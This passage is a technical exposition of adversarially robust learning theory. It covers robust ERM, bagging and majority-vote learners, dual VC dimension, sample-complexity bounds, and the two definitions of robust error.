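Nobody would choose this class for a real task. Its members are wrong at isolated points included only to make the learner fail, and anyone who looked at the class would see that "always answer +1" is the right classifier. The theorem is therefore no evidence that robust ERM fails on photographs, or on any class that people actually use. For example, robust ERM does not fail on halfspaces with norm-bounded perturbations.

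The theorem shows that a finite VC dimension does not guarantee that robust ERM will succeed, so a designer who relies on it needs some further property of the class and the perturbation set.

Parts of the objection can also be tested, starting with the isolated points. In *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*, Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2022) built a version in which the errors fill regions of positive volume. They also used a more forgiving loss, which counts an error on x only if the classifier mislabels more than a fraction ρ of U(x). Every classifier is wrong on a shared region covering exactly a fraction ρ of each input's perturbation set, and each classifier also has small private regions of error, any one of which pushes the total over ρ. Proper learners fail again, with the same constants 1/8 and 1/7, for every ρ with 0 ≤ ρ < 1. Hanneke and Shaeiri cite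 a further result in which proper learning fails at VC dimension 1 even though the learner is compared only with classifiers that resist a larger set of perturbations than the learner must.

A stronger objection is that the class lacks a constant classifier. Adding "always +1" raises the VC dimension from 1 to 2, and a proper learner can then solve the problem by always outputting that classifier. Bousquet and colleagues give a similar example in ordinary learning, where adding one constant function removes an obstacle to optimal proper learning. But robust ERM can still fail after this change. The trap classifiers are still in the class, many of them still have no robust errors on the training set, and robust ERM is not defined to prefer the constant. A regulariser that favours simple classifiers would select the constant here, but only because it was added to the class.

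*Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2020) gives a condition that rules out such a trap. Each classifier h has a set of inputs x for which h changes its label somewhere in U(x), and these sets form what the paper calls the margin class. Every robust ERM succeeds if both the original class and the margin class have finite VC dimension. In the trap, the margin class can pick out any m of the 3m inputs in group m, so its VC dimension is infinite.

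Another condition depends only on the hypothesis class. Bousquet and colleagues define the projection number of a class as the smallest k, at least 2, such that for any finite collection of its members, some member of the class agrees with the collection's majority vote wherever fewer than 1/k of the collection dissent. The projection number is n + 2 for halfspaces in n dimensions and 3 for the three-input class. For the version with m = 10 it is at least 30,045,015, because a vote over all the members is nearly unanimous at every private point and no member agrees with that vote everywhere. Combining all the groups makes the projection number infinite.

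Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that if the projection number k is finite, a proper learner succeeds in the realizable setting for every perturbation set, using on the order of (k d log k + log(1/δ))/ε examples. Their learner takes a vote over many robust ERMs and outputs a member of the class that matches the vote wherever few of the ERMs disagree with it. The result therefore doesn't show that a single robust ERM would do as well.

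When Montasser and colleagues published the theorem, they left open whether any neural network class of practical interest, such as all networks of one architecture with bounded weights, has a gap between proper and improper robust learning.

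## Combining many robust classifiers by majority vote

A majority vote over members of a class may not belong to the class, so the theorem on proper learners does not cover it. The 2019 paper by Montasser and colleagues that contains this theorem also gave a voting method that works for every class of finite VC dimension and every perturbation set, but the number of examples in its guarantee can grow exponentially with the VC dimension. Two papers from August and September 2026 removed that exponential growth with a simpler vote. They showed that, in the worst case over distributions and perturbation sets, robust learning needs at most a constant factor more examples than ordinary learning.

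### Boosting and compression

The 2019 learner works in the realizable setting. It receives m training examples and fixes a number n, proportional to d. This n is large enough that n random examples, from any distribution that some member of the class fits perfectly, have a positive chance of exposing every member with an error of 1/3 or more. The learner then takes five steps:

1. Run robust ERM on every set of n training examples, and keep the outputs as candidates. There are at most (em/n)^n of them.
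2. Inflate the training set by replacing each example with all its permitted perturbations, each carrying the original label.
3. Reduce the inflated set, which may be infinite, to a finite one. If every candidate is either right on both of two points or wrong on both, keep only one of the two.
4. Boost the candidates. Boosting puts weights on the points, finds a candidate whose weighted error is below 1/3, raises the weights of the points that this candidate gets wrong, and repeats.
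5. Draw some of the chosen candidates at random and output their majority vote.

Step 4 can always find a suitable candidate. Because of how n was chosen, the reduced set contains n points such that every classifier in the class that labels them all correctly has a weighted error below 1/3. These points are perturbations of at most n training examples. Robust ERM on those examples labels all their perturbations correctly, including the n points, so its output is a candidate with the required error.

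After enough rounds, at each point in the reduced set, at least 5/9 of the chosen candidates are right, and the same therefore holds at every permitted perturbation of every training example. The number of rounds is proportional to the logarithm of the number of points. If the random draw in step 5 changes this fraction by less than 1/18 everywhere, then at each point more than half of the remaining voters are right, so the vote has no robust errors on the training set.

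A perfect fit proves little by itself, because votes can be very flexible. The guarantee for new data comes from sample compression, an idea that Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth introduced in 1986. Each voter is the output of robust ERM on n examples, so a vote over N of them depends on at most k = nN training examples. Fix the positions of those k examples. The other m − k are then fresh tests, and a vote with robust error above ε passes all of them with probability at most (1 − ε)^(m−k). There are m^k ways to choose the positions, so with probability at least 1 − δ, the robust error is at most

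(k ln m + ln(1/δ)) / (m − k).

This argument does not use the robust loss class, so it holds even if that class has infinite dimension. It depends on how many voters we must keep in step 5.

### The dual VC dimension

At any one input, a modest random sample of the classifiers gives a good estimate of the fraction of all the classifiers that are right. But the attacker will look for an input where the sample is unrepresentative, so the estimate must be good at all inputs simultaneously. This is uniform convergence again, but with the usual roles of inputs and classifiers swapped, since the classifiers are now the random sample.

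The relevant measure of flexibility is the dual VC dimension d*, the largest number of classifiers in the class for which every pattern of labels occurs at some input. If each classifier is drawn as the region where it outputs +1, d* is the largest number of regions that can form a complete Venn diagram, with points in every combination of inside and outside. Two intervals on a line can do this, since some points can lie in both, some in only the first, some in only the second and some in neither. Three intervals cannot, because their six end points cut the line into at most seven pieces and there are eight combinations. So d* = 2 for intervals, the same as d.

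The class on which every proper learner fails has VC dimension 1 and dual VC dimension 3. For the dual dimension, take one classifier from each of three groups. These classifiers produce all eight possible label patterns. An input from a fourth group gets −1 from all three, and an input from one of the three groups gets −1 from only the other two groups' classifiers. A classifier's private point gets −1 from that classifier alone, and every other point gets +1 from all three.

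No class of VC dimension 1 has a larger d*. In general, d* is at most 2^(d+1) − 1, as Patrice Assouad proved in 1983. *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension* (2015) sketches a short proof. Suppose there were 2^(d+1) classifiers for which every pattern of labels occurred on some input. Each classifier can be named by a different string of d + 1 bits. For each position in the string, there is an input that exactly the classifiers with a 1 in that position label +1. The classifiers give these d + 1 inputs every possible labelling, which contradicts a VC dimension of d.

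The exponential bound is exact for some classes, as Chase, Chornomaz and colleagues (2024) note in *Dual VC Dimension Obstructs Sample Compression by Embeddings*. Many familiar classes have a dual VC dimension far below the bound. Halfspaces on inputs of n numbers have VC dimension n + 1 and dual VC dimension n, and for feed-forward networks with threshold units, d* is at most polynomial in d.

Step 5 needs on the order of d* voters, each of which depends on a number of examples proportional to d. The vote therefore depends on about d·d* examples, and Montasser and colleagues obtained a sample bound of order

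(d·d*/ε) log(d·d*/ε) + log(1/δ)/ε.

The product comes from *Sample compression schemes for VC classes* (Moran and Yehudayoff, 2015), which used the same thinning step to compress samples in ordinary learning. Whether such a compression can always be done with a number of examples proportional to d is a well-known open question, and Warmuth offered $600 for an answer. Montasser and colleagues suggested that progress on it might also improve robust learning. Chase and colleagues then proved that one of the most studied approaches to the question cannot avoid exponential size in general. The 2026 results proved a linear bound for robust learning without using compression.

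### Fooling many classifiers with the same perturbation

Let f_S be the output of robust ERM on a random training set S. Its expected robust error is

E over (x, y) of E over S of [ sup over z in U(x) of 1{f_S(z) ≠ y} ].

In this expression the attacker sees f_S and then picks z. Montasser moved the supremum outside the average over training sets:

E over (x, y) of [ sup over z in U(x) of Pr over S of (f_S(z) ≠ y) ].

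Here the attacker has to use the same z against all the classifiers that robust ERM might have produced. The quantity inside the brackets is the fraction of these classifiers that z fools, which we call a(x, y).

The two expressions can differ greatly. In the trap with 30 inputs and 30,045,015 classifiers, a classifier picked at random makes a robust error on any given input with probability 1/3. But each private point belongs to one classifier, so no z causes more than one in 30 million of them to err. Nearly all the voters vulnerable at x are vulnerable at different points, so the majority outvotes each one at the point where it errs.

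The first expression can stay large however many examples the learner has, but the second always becomes small as the number of examples grows. Let φ(x) be the perturbation of x that fools the largest fraction of the possible classifiers. (If no perturbation attains the maximum, one that comes arbitrarily close will do.) This rule depends on the data distribution and on how robust ERM breaks ties, but not on the particular training set, so an attacker who follows it has in effect committed to φ before training. The classical bound for ERM therefore applies, as before, and the average of a(x, y) is at most of order (d/n) log(n/d) with n examples.

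A vote over all the possible classifiers fails on (x, y) only if some z fools at least half of them, which requires a(x, y) to be at least 1/2. By Markov's inequality, the probability of this is at most twice the average of a(x, y). This bound would be enough if the learner could draw any number of new training sets, but a real learner has only one and has to create variety from it.

### Bagging robust classifiers

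The standard way to do so is bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating, which Leo Breiman introduced in 1996. It trains the same algorithm on many random resamples of one training set and lets the results vote. Montasser and colleagues had already suggested in 2019 that bagging might suit robust learning. The version that Montasser analysed in 2026 repeats three steps N times:

1. Pick a random length t between n/4 and n − 1.
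2. Draw t examples, with replacement, from the first t training examples. This is a bootstrap sample, in which some examples appear several times and others not at all.
3. Run robust ERM on the bootstrap sample.

The output is the majority vote of the N classifiers, where N is of order d* + log(1/δ). The dual VC dimension d* now affects only the number of classifiers, not the number of examples.

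The proof uses a leave-one-out test, which trains the vote on all the examples but one and checks it on the one left out. For simplicity, we assume the vote is over every possible bootstrap sample of full length. If the vote trained without example i makes a robust error on it, with witness z, then at least half of the classifiers trained on bootstrap samples without example i are wrong at z. A bootstrap sample of n − 1 examples from the full set of n leaves out example i with probability (1 − 1/n)^(n−1), which is at least 1/e, or about 37 per cent. So at least 1/(2e) of all the classifiers, or about 18 per cent, are wrong at z.

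The argument about φ works for any distribution on which some member of the class is robustly correct, including the uniform distribution over the n training examples. It shows that only a small fraction of these examples can have a perturbation that fools 18 per cent of the classifiers, so the vote can fail the leave-one-out test on only a small fraction of them.

The classical bound leaves a factor of log(n/d) in the result. To remove it, Montasser averages the square of a(x, y), which is the probability that two classifiers from independent training sets are both wrong at φ(x). Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026) bound this probability for ordinary learning in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*. Their learner splits the training set into three equal blocks, runs ERM on each and takes a majority vote. The vote is wrong at x only if at least two of the three classifiers are wrong there, and they prove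 that this has probability of order d/n, without the logarithm. In robust learning, three voters are not enough in general.

The constant in that overlap bound is large because the aim was a short proof. For d = 10 and an expected robust error of 1 per cent, the bound would require about two billion examples. The classical bound, which keeps the logarithm, requires about 183,000 with the constants that Høgsgaard states. The logarithm matters for the theory, but at this scale it adds far fewer examples than the large constant does.

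### Binomial bagging

Hanneke and Shaeiri reached the same rate independently a month later, with a different resampling scheme and a more elementary proof. They call it binomial bagging:

1. Toss a fair coin for each of the m training examples and keep those that come up heads.
2. Run robust ERM on the examples kept.
3. Do this for all 2^m possible outcomes of the coins, and give each input the label that most of the resulting classifiers give it.

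Running robust ERM 2^m times is infeasible, but a random sample of subsets approximates the full vote well enough, and the number of subsets needed again grows with d*. The analysis also assumes that robust ERM is deterministic and that its output doesn't depend on the order of its examples.

Choosing subsets by fair coin tosses makes every subset equally likely, and half of them contain example i. In the realizable setting, every classifier trained on a subset containing example i is correct on all of U(x_i), so any voter that errs at some z in U(x_i) must have been trained on a subset that omits example i.

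### At most 60d mistakes

Suppose some member of the class has no robust errors on a set of m examples. Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that if we leave out each example in turn and train the vote on the other m − 1, the vote makes a robust error on the left-out example at most 60d times, regardless of m or the size of the perturbation sets. The bound holds for every such set of examples, so it involves no probability.

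Let q be the number of mistakes, and for each mistaken example i, fix a witness z_i in U(x_i). The proof compares two counts of the subsets of the m examples.

For each mistaken example i, the vote without it is wrong at z_i, so at least half of the subsets that omit i give a classifier that errs there. These make up at least a quarter of all 2^m subsets. This first count therefore gives an average, over all subsets, of at least q/4 errors on the q witnesses.

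Let g be the fraction of subsets whose classifier errs on at least q/5 witnesses. No classifier errs on more than q witnesses, so the average number of errors is at most gq + (1 − g)q/5. For this bound to reach q/4, g must be at least 1/16.

The second count shows that no single pattern of errors can be common. Only the errors at the q fixed witnesses matter now, so Sauer's lemma applies, the same bound on patterns that appears in the classical proof for ERM. If q is larger than d, the members of the class can produce at most (eq/d)^d patterns of error on the witnesses. The fraction 1/16 of subsets found above is spread over at most this many patterns, so one pattern with at least q/5 errors comes from at least

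2^m / (16 (eq/d)^d)

subsets. But a classifier that errs at z_i must come from a subset without example i. Every subset that leads to this pattern therefore omits the same q/5 or more examples, and at most 2^(m − q/5) subsets do that. Putting the two counts together gives

2^(q/5) ≤ 16 (eq/d)^d.

The left side grows exponentially in q, and the right side only like a power of q. At q = 60d, the left side is 4,096^d and the right side is about 16 × 163^d, which is smaller for every d ≥ 1. The inequality also fails for every larger q, so q is less than 60d. (If q is at most d, or if d = 0, there is nothing left to prove.)

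Hanneke and Shaeiri mention another way to finish the proof, which uses information theory and explains why the VC dimension limits the mistakes. Each error at a witness reveals that a particular coin came up tails, so a classifier with q/5 errors reveals the results of at least q/5 tosses. But a class of VC dimension d has so few error patterns that a pattern can carry only about d log₂(eq/d) bits. The number of mistakes therefore cannot be much larger than d.

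The robust ERM in this proof must be exact, with no robust errors on the examples it keeps. Adversarial training does not guarantee this. An adversarially trained network may make a witness error on an example that was in its subset, so the second count is no longer valid.

### What the bound means in examples

Random examples are interchangeable, so leaving one out and testing on it is equivalent to training on m − 1 examples and testing on a new one. The expected robust error of the vote trained on m − 1 examples is therefore at most 60d/m. For d = 10, this bound is 1 per cent when m = 60,000.

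The constant 60 has to cover d = 1, where the inequality is least favourable. Solving the inequality directly for d = 10 gives q of at most 348, which reduces the requirement to about 35,000 examples. The classical formula for ordinary ERM, with no attacker, guarantees the same expected error with about 28,000.

For d = 10, the leading term d·d* in the 2019 bound is 10 × 2,047 = 20,470 in the worst case, compared with 10 in the new bound. With a leading term of 20,470, the compression formula requires about 36 million examples for a robust error of 1 per cent, even if we set the hidden constants to 1 and ignore δ. The improvement is much smaller for classes with a small d*, such as intervals.

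The trap from the previous section shows how much a vote can improve on the classifiers it combines. In the version with 30,000 inputs, the target is robust on 20,000 of them, and the learner gets 10,000 examples. Every proper learner has an expected robust error of at least 25 per cent on some target. The class has VC dimension 1, so binomial bagging has an expected robust error of at most 60/10,001, or about 0.6 per cent, on every target. Each voter comes from a proper learner that has seen only about half the data, so a typical voter may do very badly on its own.

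A bound on the expected error still allows the vote to do badly on some training sets. Markov's inequality would turn this bound into a guarantee with probability 1 − δ, but it would multiply the number of examples needed by 1/δ, which is 100 for 99 per cent confidence. Both 2026 papers avoid this with a technique that Ishaq Aden-Ali and three co-authors published in 2023. In Hanneke and Shaeiri's version, the learner trains a separate vote on the first t examples, for every t from about m/4 to m − 1. Each vote can be tested on example t + 1, which was not used to train it, and with high probability the average robust error of these votes is small. The learner then outputs a majority vote of the votes. If this final vote is wrong at some z, at least half of the separate votes are wrong there too, so its robust error is at most twice their average.

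### Why the rates cannot be improved

With this step, the number of examples in the realizable setting is of order

(d + log(1/δ))/ε,

for every class of VC dimension d, every perturbation set and every distribution on which some member has zero robust error. In the agnostic setting, Hanneke and Shaeiri obtain (d + log(1/δ))/ε². In both settings, the optimal order for ordinary learning is the same.

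When U(x) = {x}, the lower bounds of ordinary learning apply, so no bound that depends only on d, ε and δ can have a smaller order and hold for all perturbation sets. A learner may need far fewer examples for other perturbation sets, such as the one that lets the attacker replace any input with any other.

In the earlier paper *Adversarially Robust Learning*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022) constructed a learner that is close to the best possible for each combination of class and perturbation set. They also defined a complexity measure that determines how many examples this learner needs, and conjectured that the measure is never much larger than the VC dimension. Montasser's leave-one-out bound proves that conjecture. A second conjecture, on the exact number of examples needed for each combination, was still open when Hanneke and Shaeiri wrote in September 2026.

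The rates are worst cases over distributions, so they are consistent with results in which robustness requires more samples than accuracy for a particular distribution.

### Learning the threshold when no classifier is perfect

In the agnostic setting, even the best member of the class makes robust errors, and a plain majority vote can add too much error. The score of an input is the fraction of voters that label it +1. If the true label y is −1 and the attacker can find a z with a score of 0.6, then z fools 60 per cent of the voters, but the majority vote is simply wrong. Rounding at one half can therefore double the error. If the best member has a robust error of 10 per cent, this argument guarantees only that the vote's robust error is at most about 20 per cent.

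Hanneke and Shaeiri keep the scores and learn where to cut them:

1. Divide the m examples into thirds of size k, leaving out any remainder. For each t from k to 2k − 1, compute the binomial-bagging score from the first t examples.
2. Average these k scores.
3. On the last third, which the voters have not seen, find the threshold u with the fewest robust errors, taking the largest such u if there is a tie.
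4. Output +1 wherever the averaged score is at least u, and −1 elsewhere.

The thresholds range from 0 to 2, so that the learner can also choose to answer +1 everywhere or −1 everywhere.

An averaging argument shows that a good threshold exists. The loss on an example is the largest fraction of voters that one perturbation can fool. If y = −1 and the highest score in U(x) is 0.3, the loss is 0.3, and the example is misclassified by thresholds from 0 to 0.3, which make up 30 per cent of the range from 0 to 1. If y = +1, the thresholds above the lowest score misclassify the example, and they again make up a fraction of the range equal to the loss. The robust error averaged over all thresholds between 0 and 1 therefore equals the expected loss, so at least one threshold has a robust error no higher than the expected loss.

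Choosing u takes few examples. Each held-out example matters only through one number, the highest score in U(x) if y = −1 or the lowest if y = +1, so choosing u amounts to learning a threshold on a line. The class of such thresholds has VC dimension 1, whatever the original class was.

It remains to show that the loss is close to the best member's robust error. Suppose the best member makes r robust errors on m examples. On the examples it keeps, a voter makes no more robust errors than the best member does, which is r/2 on average over the coin tosses. The voter may do worse on the omitted examples. But the coins split the examples at random, so the largest difference between the two halves in any class member's error count, at fixed witnesses, is on average of order √(dm). The total leave-one-out loss is therefore at most r plus a term of order √(dm). Dividing by m leaves an excess of order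 √(d/m), which corresponds to the d/ε² in the sample bound.

A refinement of this argument gives a better rate when the best member is nearly perfect. If its robust error is R*, the learner's excess error is of order

√(R*(d + log(1/δ))/m) + (d + log(1/δ))/m.

For example, suppose d + log(1/δ) is 15 and m is 150,000. Ignoring constants, the excess is about 1 per cent if R* is close to 1, but only about 0.1 per cent if R* is 1 per cent. If R* = 0, the formula reduces to the realizable rate. The learner doesn't need R* as an input.

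In the agnostic setting, Montasser's learner runs robust ERM once to find the largest subset of the training set that some member of the class fits robustly, then boosts the bagging algorithm on that subset. This approach needs more examples by a factor of about log² n.

### Turning the vote back into one classifier

A designer may want to replace the vote with a single member of the class, for example because it is smaller or easier to inspect. Whether this is possible depends on the projection number k from the previous section. For any vote, some member of the class agrees with the majority at every point where fewer than 1/k of the voters dissent.

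For thresholds on a line, k is 2. A majority vote of thresholds is their median (or one of the two middle ones, if there is an even number of them), so the vote is also in the class.

A majority vote of intervals can produce a classifier that no single interval can. Suppose five voters are the intervals [0, 10], [0, 3], [0, 3], [7, 10] and [7, 10]. The majority gives +1 on [0, 3] and [7, 10] and −1 in between. Two of the five voters dissent on each of the +1 pieces, and only one dissents between them. A single interval such as [0, 3] still agrees with the majority everywhere that fewer than a third of the voters dissent.

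This always works for intervals if the class contains every kind of interval, including unbounded ones and the empty one. Bousquet and colleagues give its projection number as 3. This is because an interval can fit any set of labelled points unless a −1 lies between two +1s. Take any three points where fewer than a third of the voters disagree with the majority at each point. Even added together, these dissenters are fewer than the total number of voters, so at least one voter agrees with the majority at all three points. That voter is an interval, so the majority's labels there cannot be +1, −1, +1. Since this holds for any three such points, one interval fits the majority's labels at all such points.

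For a class with finite projection number k, Hanneke and Shaeiri replace each binomial-bagging vote with a member of the class that agrees with the majority wherever fewer than 1/k of the voters dissent. If that member makes a robust error at z_i, at least 1/k of the voters trained without example i must be wrong there, because otherwise it would have followed the majority and been right. Counting subsets in the same two ways as before, with 1/k in place of one half, then shows that the number of leave-one-out mistakes is at most of order k d log k.

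Getting a guarantee that holds with high probability takes one more step, since a vote over several of these members could leave the class again. The learner instead produces one member for each of many initial portions of the training set, samples about log(1/δ) of them at random, and uses held-out examples to choose the one with the fewest robust errors. This gives the sample bound stated above, (k d log k + log(1/δ))/ε. For ordinary learning, the earlier bound by Bousquet and colleagues had a factor of k² where this one has k, and also multiplied the log(1/δ) term by k².

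Other proper learners sometimes need fewer samples than this one. For halfspaces on 32 by 32 colour images, k is 3,074 and d is 3,073, so k d log k is about 76 million. A single run of robust ERM has a much smaller sample bound, because the robust loss class of halfspaces has dimension 3,073 and the bound has only an extra factor of log(1/ε).

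## When robustness takes more examples than accuracy

Well-known papers prove that robustness can need far more examples than accuracy. Their theorems are correct, and they are consistent with the finding that robustness adds at most a constant factor to the worst-case sample size. Some of the lower bounds concern one distribution that makes ordinary learning unusually easy, and others use a different definition of robust error. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) described a problem where one example is enough for accuracy, while the number needed for robustness grows with the dimension of the inputs. Other papers have lower bounds that grow exponentially.

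### Two Gaussian clouds

In the model of Schmidt and colleagues, each input is a list of n numbers. The positive class is centred at a hidden vector θ of length about √n, and the negative class at −θ. The model generates each example by picking a label at random and adding Gaussian noise to every coordinate of that class's centre. The noise has a standard deviation σ of order n^(1/4), so in high dimensions it is much larger than a typical coordinate of θ, which is about 1. The attacker may change each coordinate by up to γ.

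Suppose that n is a million, every coordinate of θ is +1 or −1, σ is 15.8 and γ is 1/4. The learner gets a single example (x, y) and uses w = yx as the weights of a linear classifier. Each weight is the correct +1 or −1 plus noise about sixteen times as large. On a new positive input x′, each coordinate adds 1 to the score w·x′ on average, so the score averages 1,000,000. Most of the noise cancels across coordinates, leaving a standard deviation of only about 250,000. The classifier is wrong only if the score falls four standard deviations below its average, so the error is about 0.003 per cent.

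The attacker can stop the noise from cancelling by moving every coordinate of x′ by 1/4 against the sign of its weight. This lowers the score by a quarter of the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is about 12.6 million, nearly all of it noise, so the score drops by about 3.2 million and the robust error is practically 100 per cent. Each change is only about a sixtieth of the noise already in the coordinate.

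More examples help because averaging yx over them reduces the noise in the weights. With 15 examples, the attack lowers the score by about 840,000, but the score stays positive on average and the robust error falls below 1 per cent. In 100 million dimensions, where σ would be 50, one example is still enough for accuracy, but robustness takes about 117.

Averaging succeeds with order γ²√n examples, for γ up to 1/4 and not too close to zero. Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no learner can do much better. With fewer than order γ²√n/log n examples, the expected robust error is practically one half, about the same as for a classifier that always gives the same answer.

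The proof of the lower bound draws θ at random from a standard Gaussian distribution. The m training examples determine a best estimate z of θ. Given only these data, a new positive input follows a Gaussian distribution centred at z, and a new negative input follows one of the same shape centred at −z. If no coordinate of z is larger than γ in absolute value, the attacker can subtract z from every positive input and add it to every negative one. Both classes then have the same distribution, centred at zero, so any classifier is wrong half the time on average. A typical coordinate of z has size √(m/(σ² + m)), and the largest is about √(2 ln n) times that. With σ² of order √n, the attack therefore works until m reaches order γ²√n/log n.

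This attacker needs to know the training set but not the classifier. An attacker who commits to a rule before training does not increase the number of examples needed in the worst case. The result is consistent with this because z depends on the training examples.

### Why the two results agree

Linear classifiers on n numbers have VC dimension n + 1, so the distribution-free upper bound on the number of examples needed for a robust error of ε is of order n/ε. For a million dimensions and an error of 1 per cent, that is 100 million examples before constants, while the Gaussian problem above needs 15. The lower bound of order √n/log n is consistent with this upper bound because it is smaller.

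It is surprising that ordinary learning needs only one example in this comparison, since on the worst distribution it also requires order n/ε. The two clouds are a very easy distribution for accuracy, and the attacker removes part of that advantage. Hanneke and Shaeiri make the same distinction between their distribution-free result and the distribution-specific sample requirement in the 2018 paper. Schmidt and colleagues ended by asking whether order n examples, which are enough to learn a halfspace, would still be enough with an attacker at test time. Cullina and his co-authors showed that they are enough for halfspaces.

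A pilot study of ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to how much data robustness needs. If ordinary accuracy stops improving after 10,000 images, robust accuracy may still be rising. The distribution-free bound is a safe upper limit on the number of examples, but a particular problem may need far fewer.

A small change to the problem can also remove the need for extra examples. In a second model from the same paper, every coordinate is +1 or −1 and matches its class's pattern slightly more than half the time. One example is again enough for accuracy, and linear classifiers again need order √n/log n examples for robustness at the largest perturbations they can withstand. But a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to +1 or −1 undoes every change smaller than 1, so it needs only one example for robustness as well.

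The paper's image experiments, now eight years old, are consistent with robustness needing more examples than accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, an adversarially trained network fitted the training set even under attack. On new images it was right about 87 per cent of the time without an attack and 47 per cent with one. Researchers have since found similarly large gaps between robust accuracy on training images and on new ones in other networks. In the paper's experiments on SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 images of house numbers, ordinary accuracy levelled off with far fewer training images than robust accuracy. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or white, building a rounding layer into the network greatly reduced the number of examples needed for robustness, but it made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

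### When a perturbed input has its own correct label

The exponential lower bounds use the less common definition of robust error, which judges h(z) by the correct label of z itself. If c is the target, the function that gives every input its correct label, this robust error is

Pr over x of [ h(z) ≠ c(z) for some z in U(x) ].

It can be called own-label robust error, and the usual kind original-label robust error. Own-label error is also known as "error-region" or "exact-in-the-ball" risk, and original-label error as "corrupted-input" or "constant-in-the-ball" risk.

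Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, prefer the own-label version because the original-label one can penalise a perfect classifier. Suppose the correct label for a string of bits depends on whether the number of ones is odd. Flipping any bit changes the correct label, so a perfect classifier has an original-label robust error of 100 per cent, although its own-label robust error is always zero.

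But in the own-label version, a training example gives the correct label of x and not of the other members of U(x), so the learner cannot count robust errors on the training set and therefore cannot run robust ERM. The proofs for majority votes fail for the same reason. They require each voter to be right on all of U(x) for every example it was trained on, and the learner can ensure this only if one known label applies to the whole set.

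A small example shows how much harder this makes the problem. Let c₁ output the first bit of a string and c₂ the second, and suppose these two bits are always equal in the data. Gourdeau and colleagues point out that no number of examples can show which function is the target. Flipping either bit makes c₁ and c₂ disagree, so any classifier's output on the changed string is wrong for one of the two targets. For at least one of them, the learner's expected own-label robust error is therefore at least one half. They extend the argument to every non-trivial class of functions on bit strings, proving that no polynomial number of examples is enough for all distributions, even if the attacker can flip only one bit.

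Under the original-label definition, the same attacker can change the output of c₁ or c₂ on every input, so both have a robust error of 100 per cent. A learner that only has to match the better one can therefore output anything. The published version of *Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning under Evasion and Hybrid Attacks*, by Dimitrios Diochnos, Saeed Mahloujifar and Mohammad Mahmoody, makes this point about positive results in general. When the attacker is strong enough to change correct labels, the best classifier may do so badly that matching it is trivial.

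### Conjunctions and the log n threshold

This can also happen with less contrived data. A monotone conjunction outputs +1 exactly when certain chosen bits are all 1. In one example, the inputs are uniformly random 100-bit strings, an attacker can flip up to ten bits, and the target is one of two monotone conjunctions that each depend on a different set of 20 bits. A random string satisfies a given conjunction with probability one in 1,048,576. With 50,000 examples, there is a 91 per cent chance that none satisfies either conjunction, in which case every label is −1 and the learner cannot tell which is the target.

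This does not matter for ordinary accuracy, since always answering −1 is wrong on about one string in a million. But 59 per cent of strings have at least ten ones among the first target's 20 bits, and an attacker can then change that target's label to +1 with at most ten flips, without affecting the other's label. Counting both targets, the attacker can start from 83 per cent of strings and reach a point where the targets disagree. Any classifier is wrong there for one of the targets, so on these training sets its own-label robust error averages at least 41 per cent for one of the two targets. By comparison, about 7,400 examples guarantee an ordinary error of at most 1 per cent for conjunctions on 100 bits, with 99 per cent confidence and for any distribution.

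*Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* uses such pairs to prove that, against b flips, the number of examples must grow almost as fast as 4^b. If b grows faster than log n, this exceeds every polynomial in n. With b up to log n, a polynomial number of examples is enough for conjunctions and decision lists (chains of if-then rules) under the uniform distribution and others in which neighbouring strings have similar probabilities. But the polynomial in the proven bound can be very large. For rules that test two bits each, its exponent is of order 16,000.

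Robust learning becomes easy for the two target conjunctions under the original-label definition, even with the same data and attacker. The conjunction of all 100 bits belongs to the class and almost never outputs +1, even after the attacker flips ten bits. Its original-label robust error is about one in a million for either target, and a training set with only negative labels is enough to find it.

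### Exponential bounds in high dimensions

In *Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019) prove exponential own-label bounds for a wider range of problems, including halfspaces with Gaussian inputs. For a training set of size m, they pick two possible targets that disagree on roughly one input in 100m. With 99 per cent probability, the training set contains no input on which the targets disagree, so for one of the targets the learner has almost a one in two chance of an ordinary error of at least order 1/m. In many high-dimensional spaces, even a very small region of errors lies within a short distance of nearly every input, so the attacker can move nearly every input into it.

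The bound in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, by the same three authors, implies that when an attacker can flip 500 bits of a 10,000-bit string, own-label robust error can be below one half only if ordinary error is below e^(−50), or about 2 in 10^22. For conjunctions, even 10^19 examples cannot guarantee an ordinary error that low, whereas about 694,000 are enough for an ordinary error of 1 per cent.

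The same geometry that places many strings near an error also places many near a string with a different label. If at least about 2 in 10^22 strings are positive, at least half of all strings lie within 500 bit flips of a positive one. These exponential bounds therefore concern attackers who can often change the correct label. The two definitions agree for invisible changes to a photograph, so the optimal distribution-free rates apply under both.

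In other applications, someone has to decide which definition of error fits. A spammer who rewrites enough of a message may turn it into a legitimate one, and a filter that then accepts it has made no mistake. If own-label error is the right measure and the attacker has many options, collecting more random examples is a poor strategy. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, 2023) shows that asking for the correct labels of points near the training examples does not remove the exponential growth in the data needed either. A stronger query does work for many classes. The learner asks whether its classifier is correct everywhere the attacker can reach from a training input, and receives a counterexample if it is not.

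### Replacing labels with unlabelled data

Under the original-label definition, much of the extra data can be unlabelled. Robustness requires a classifier's output to stay the same around each input, and a learner can train for this without knowing the label. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues prove this for the Gaussian model in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), using self-training. The learner trains a first classifier on the labelled examples, uses it to label the unlabelled inputs, and trains the final classifier on the result.

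In the example with a million dimensions, the classifier trained on one example has an error of 0.003 per cent. It will almost certainly label 15 further inputs correctly, and averaging those gives a robust error below 1 per cent, so the learner needs one label instead of 15. The theorem also covers a first classifier that is wrong up to a third of the time, although its guarantee then requires 72 times as many inputs as the corresponding guarantee for labelled data. If only half the unlabelled data belong to the two clouds, the learner needs twice as many relevant inputs, and so four times as many inputs in total.

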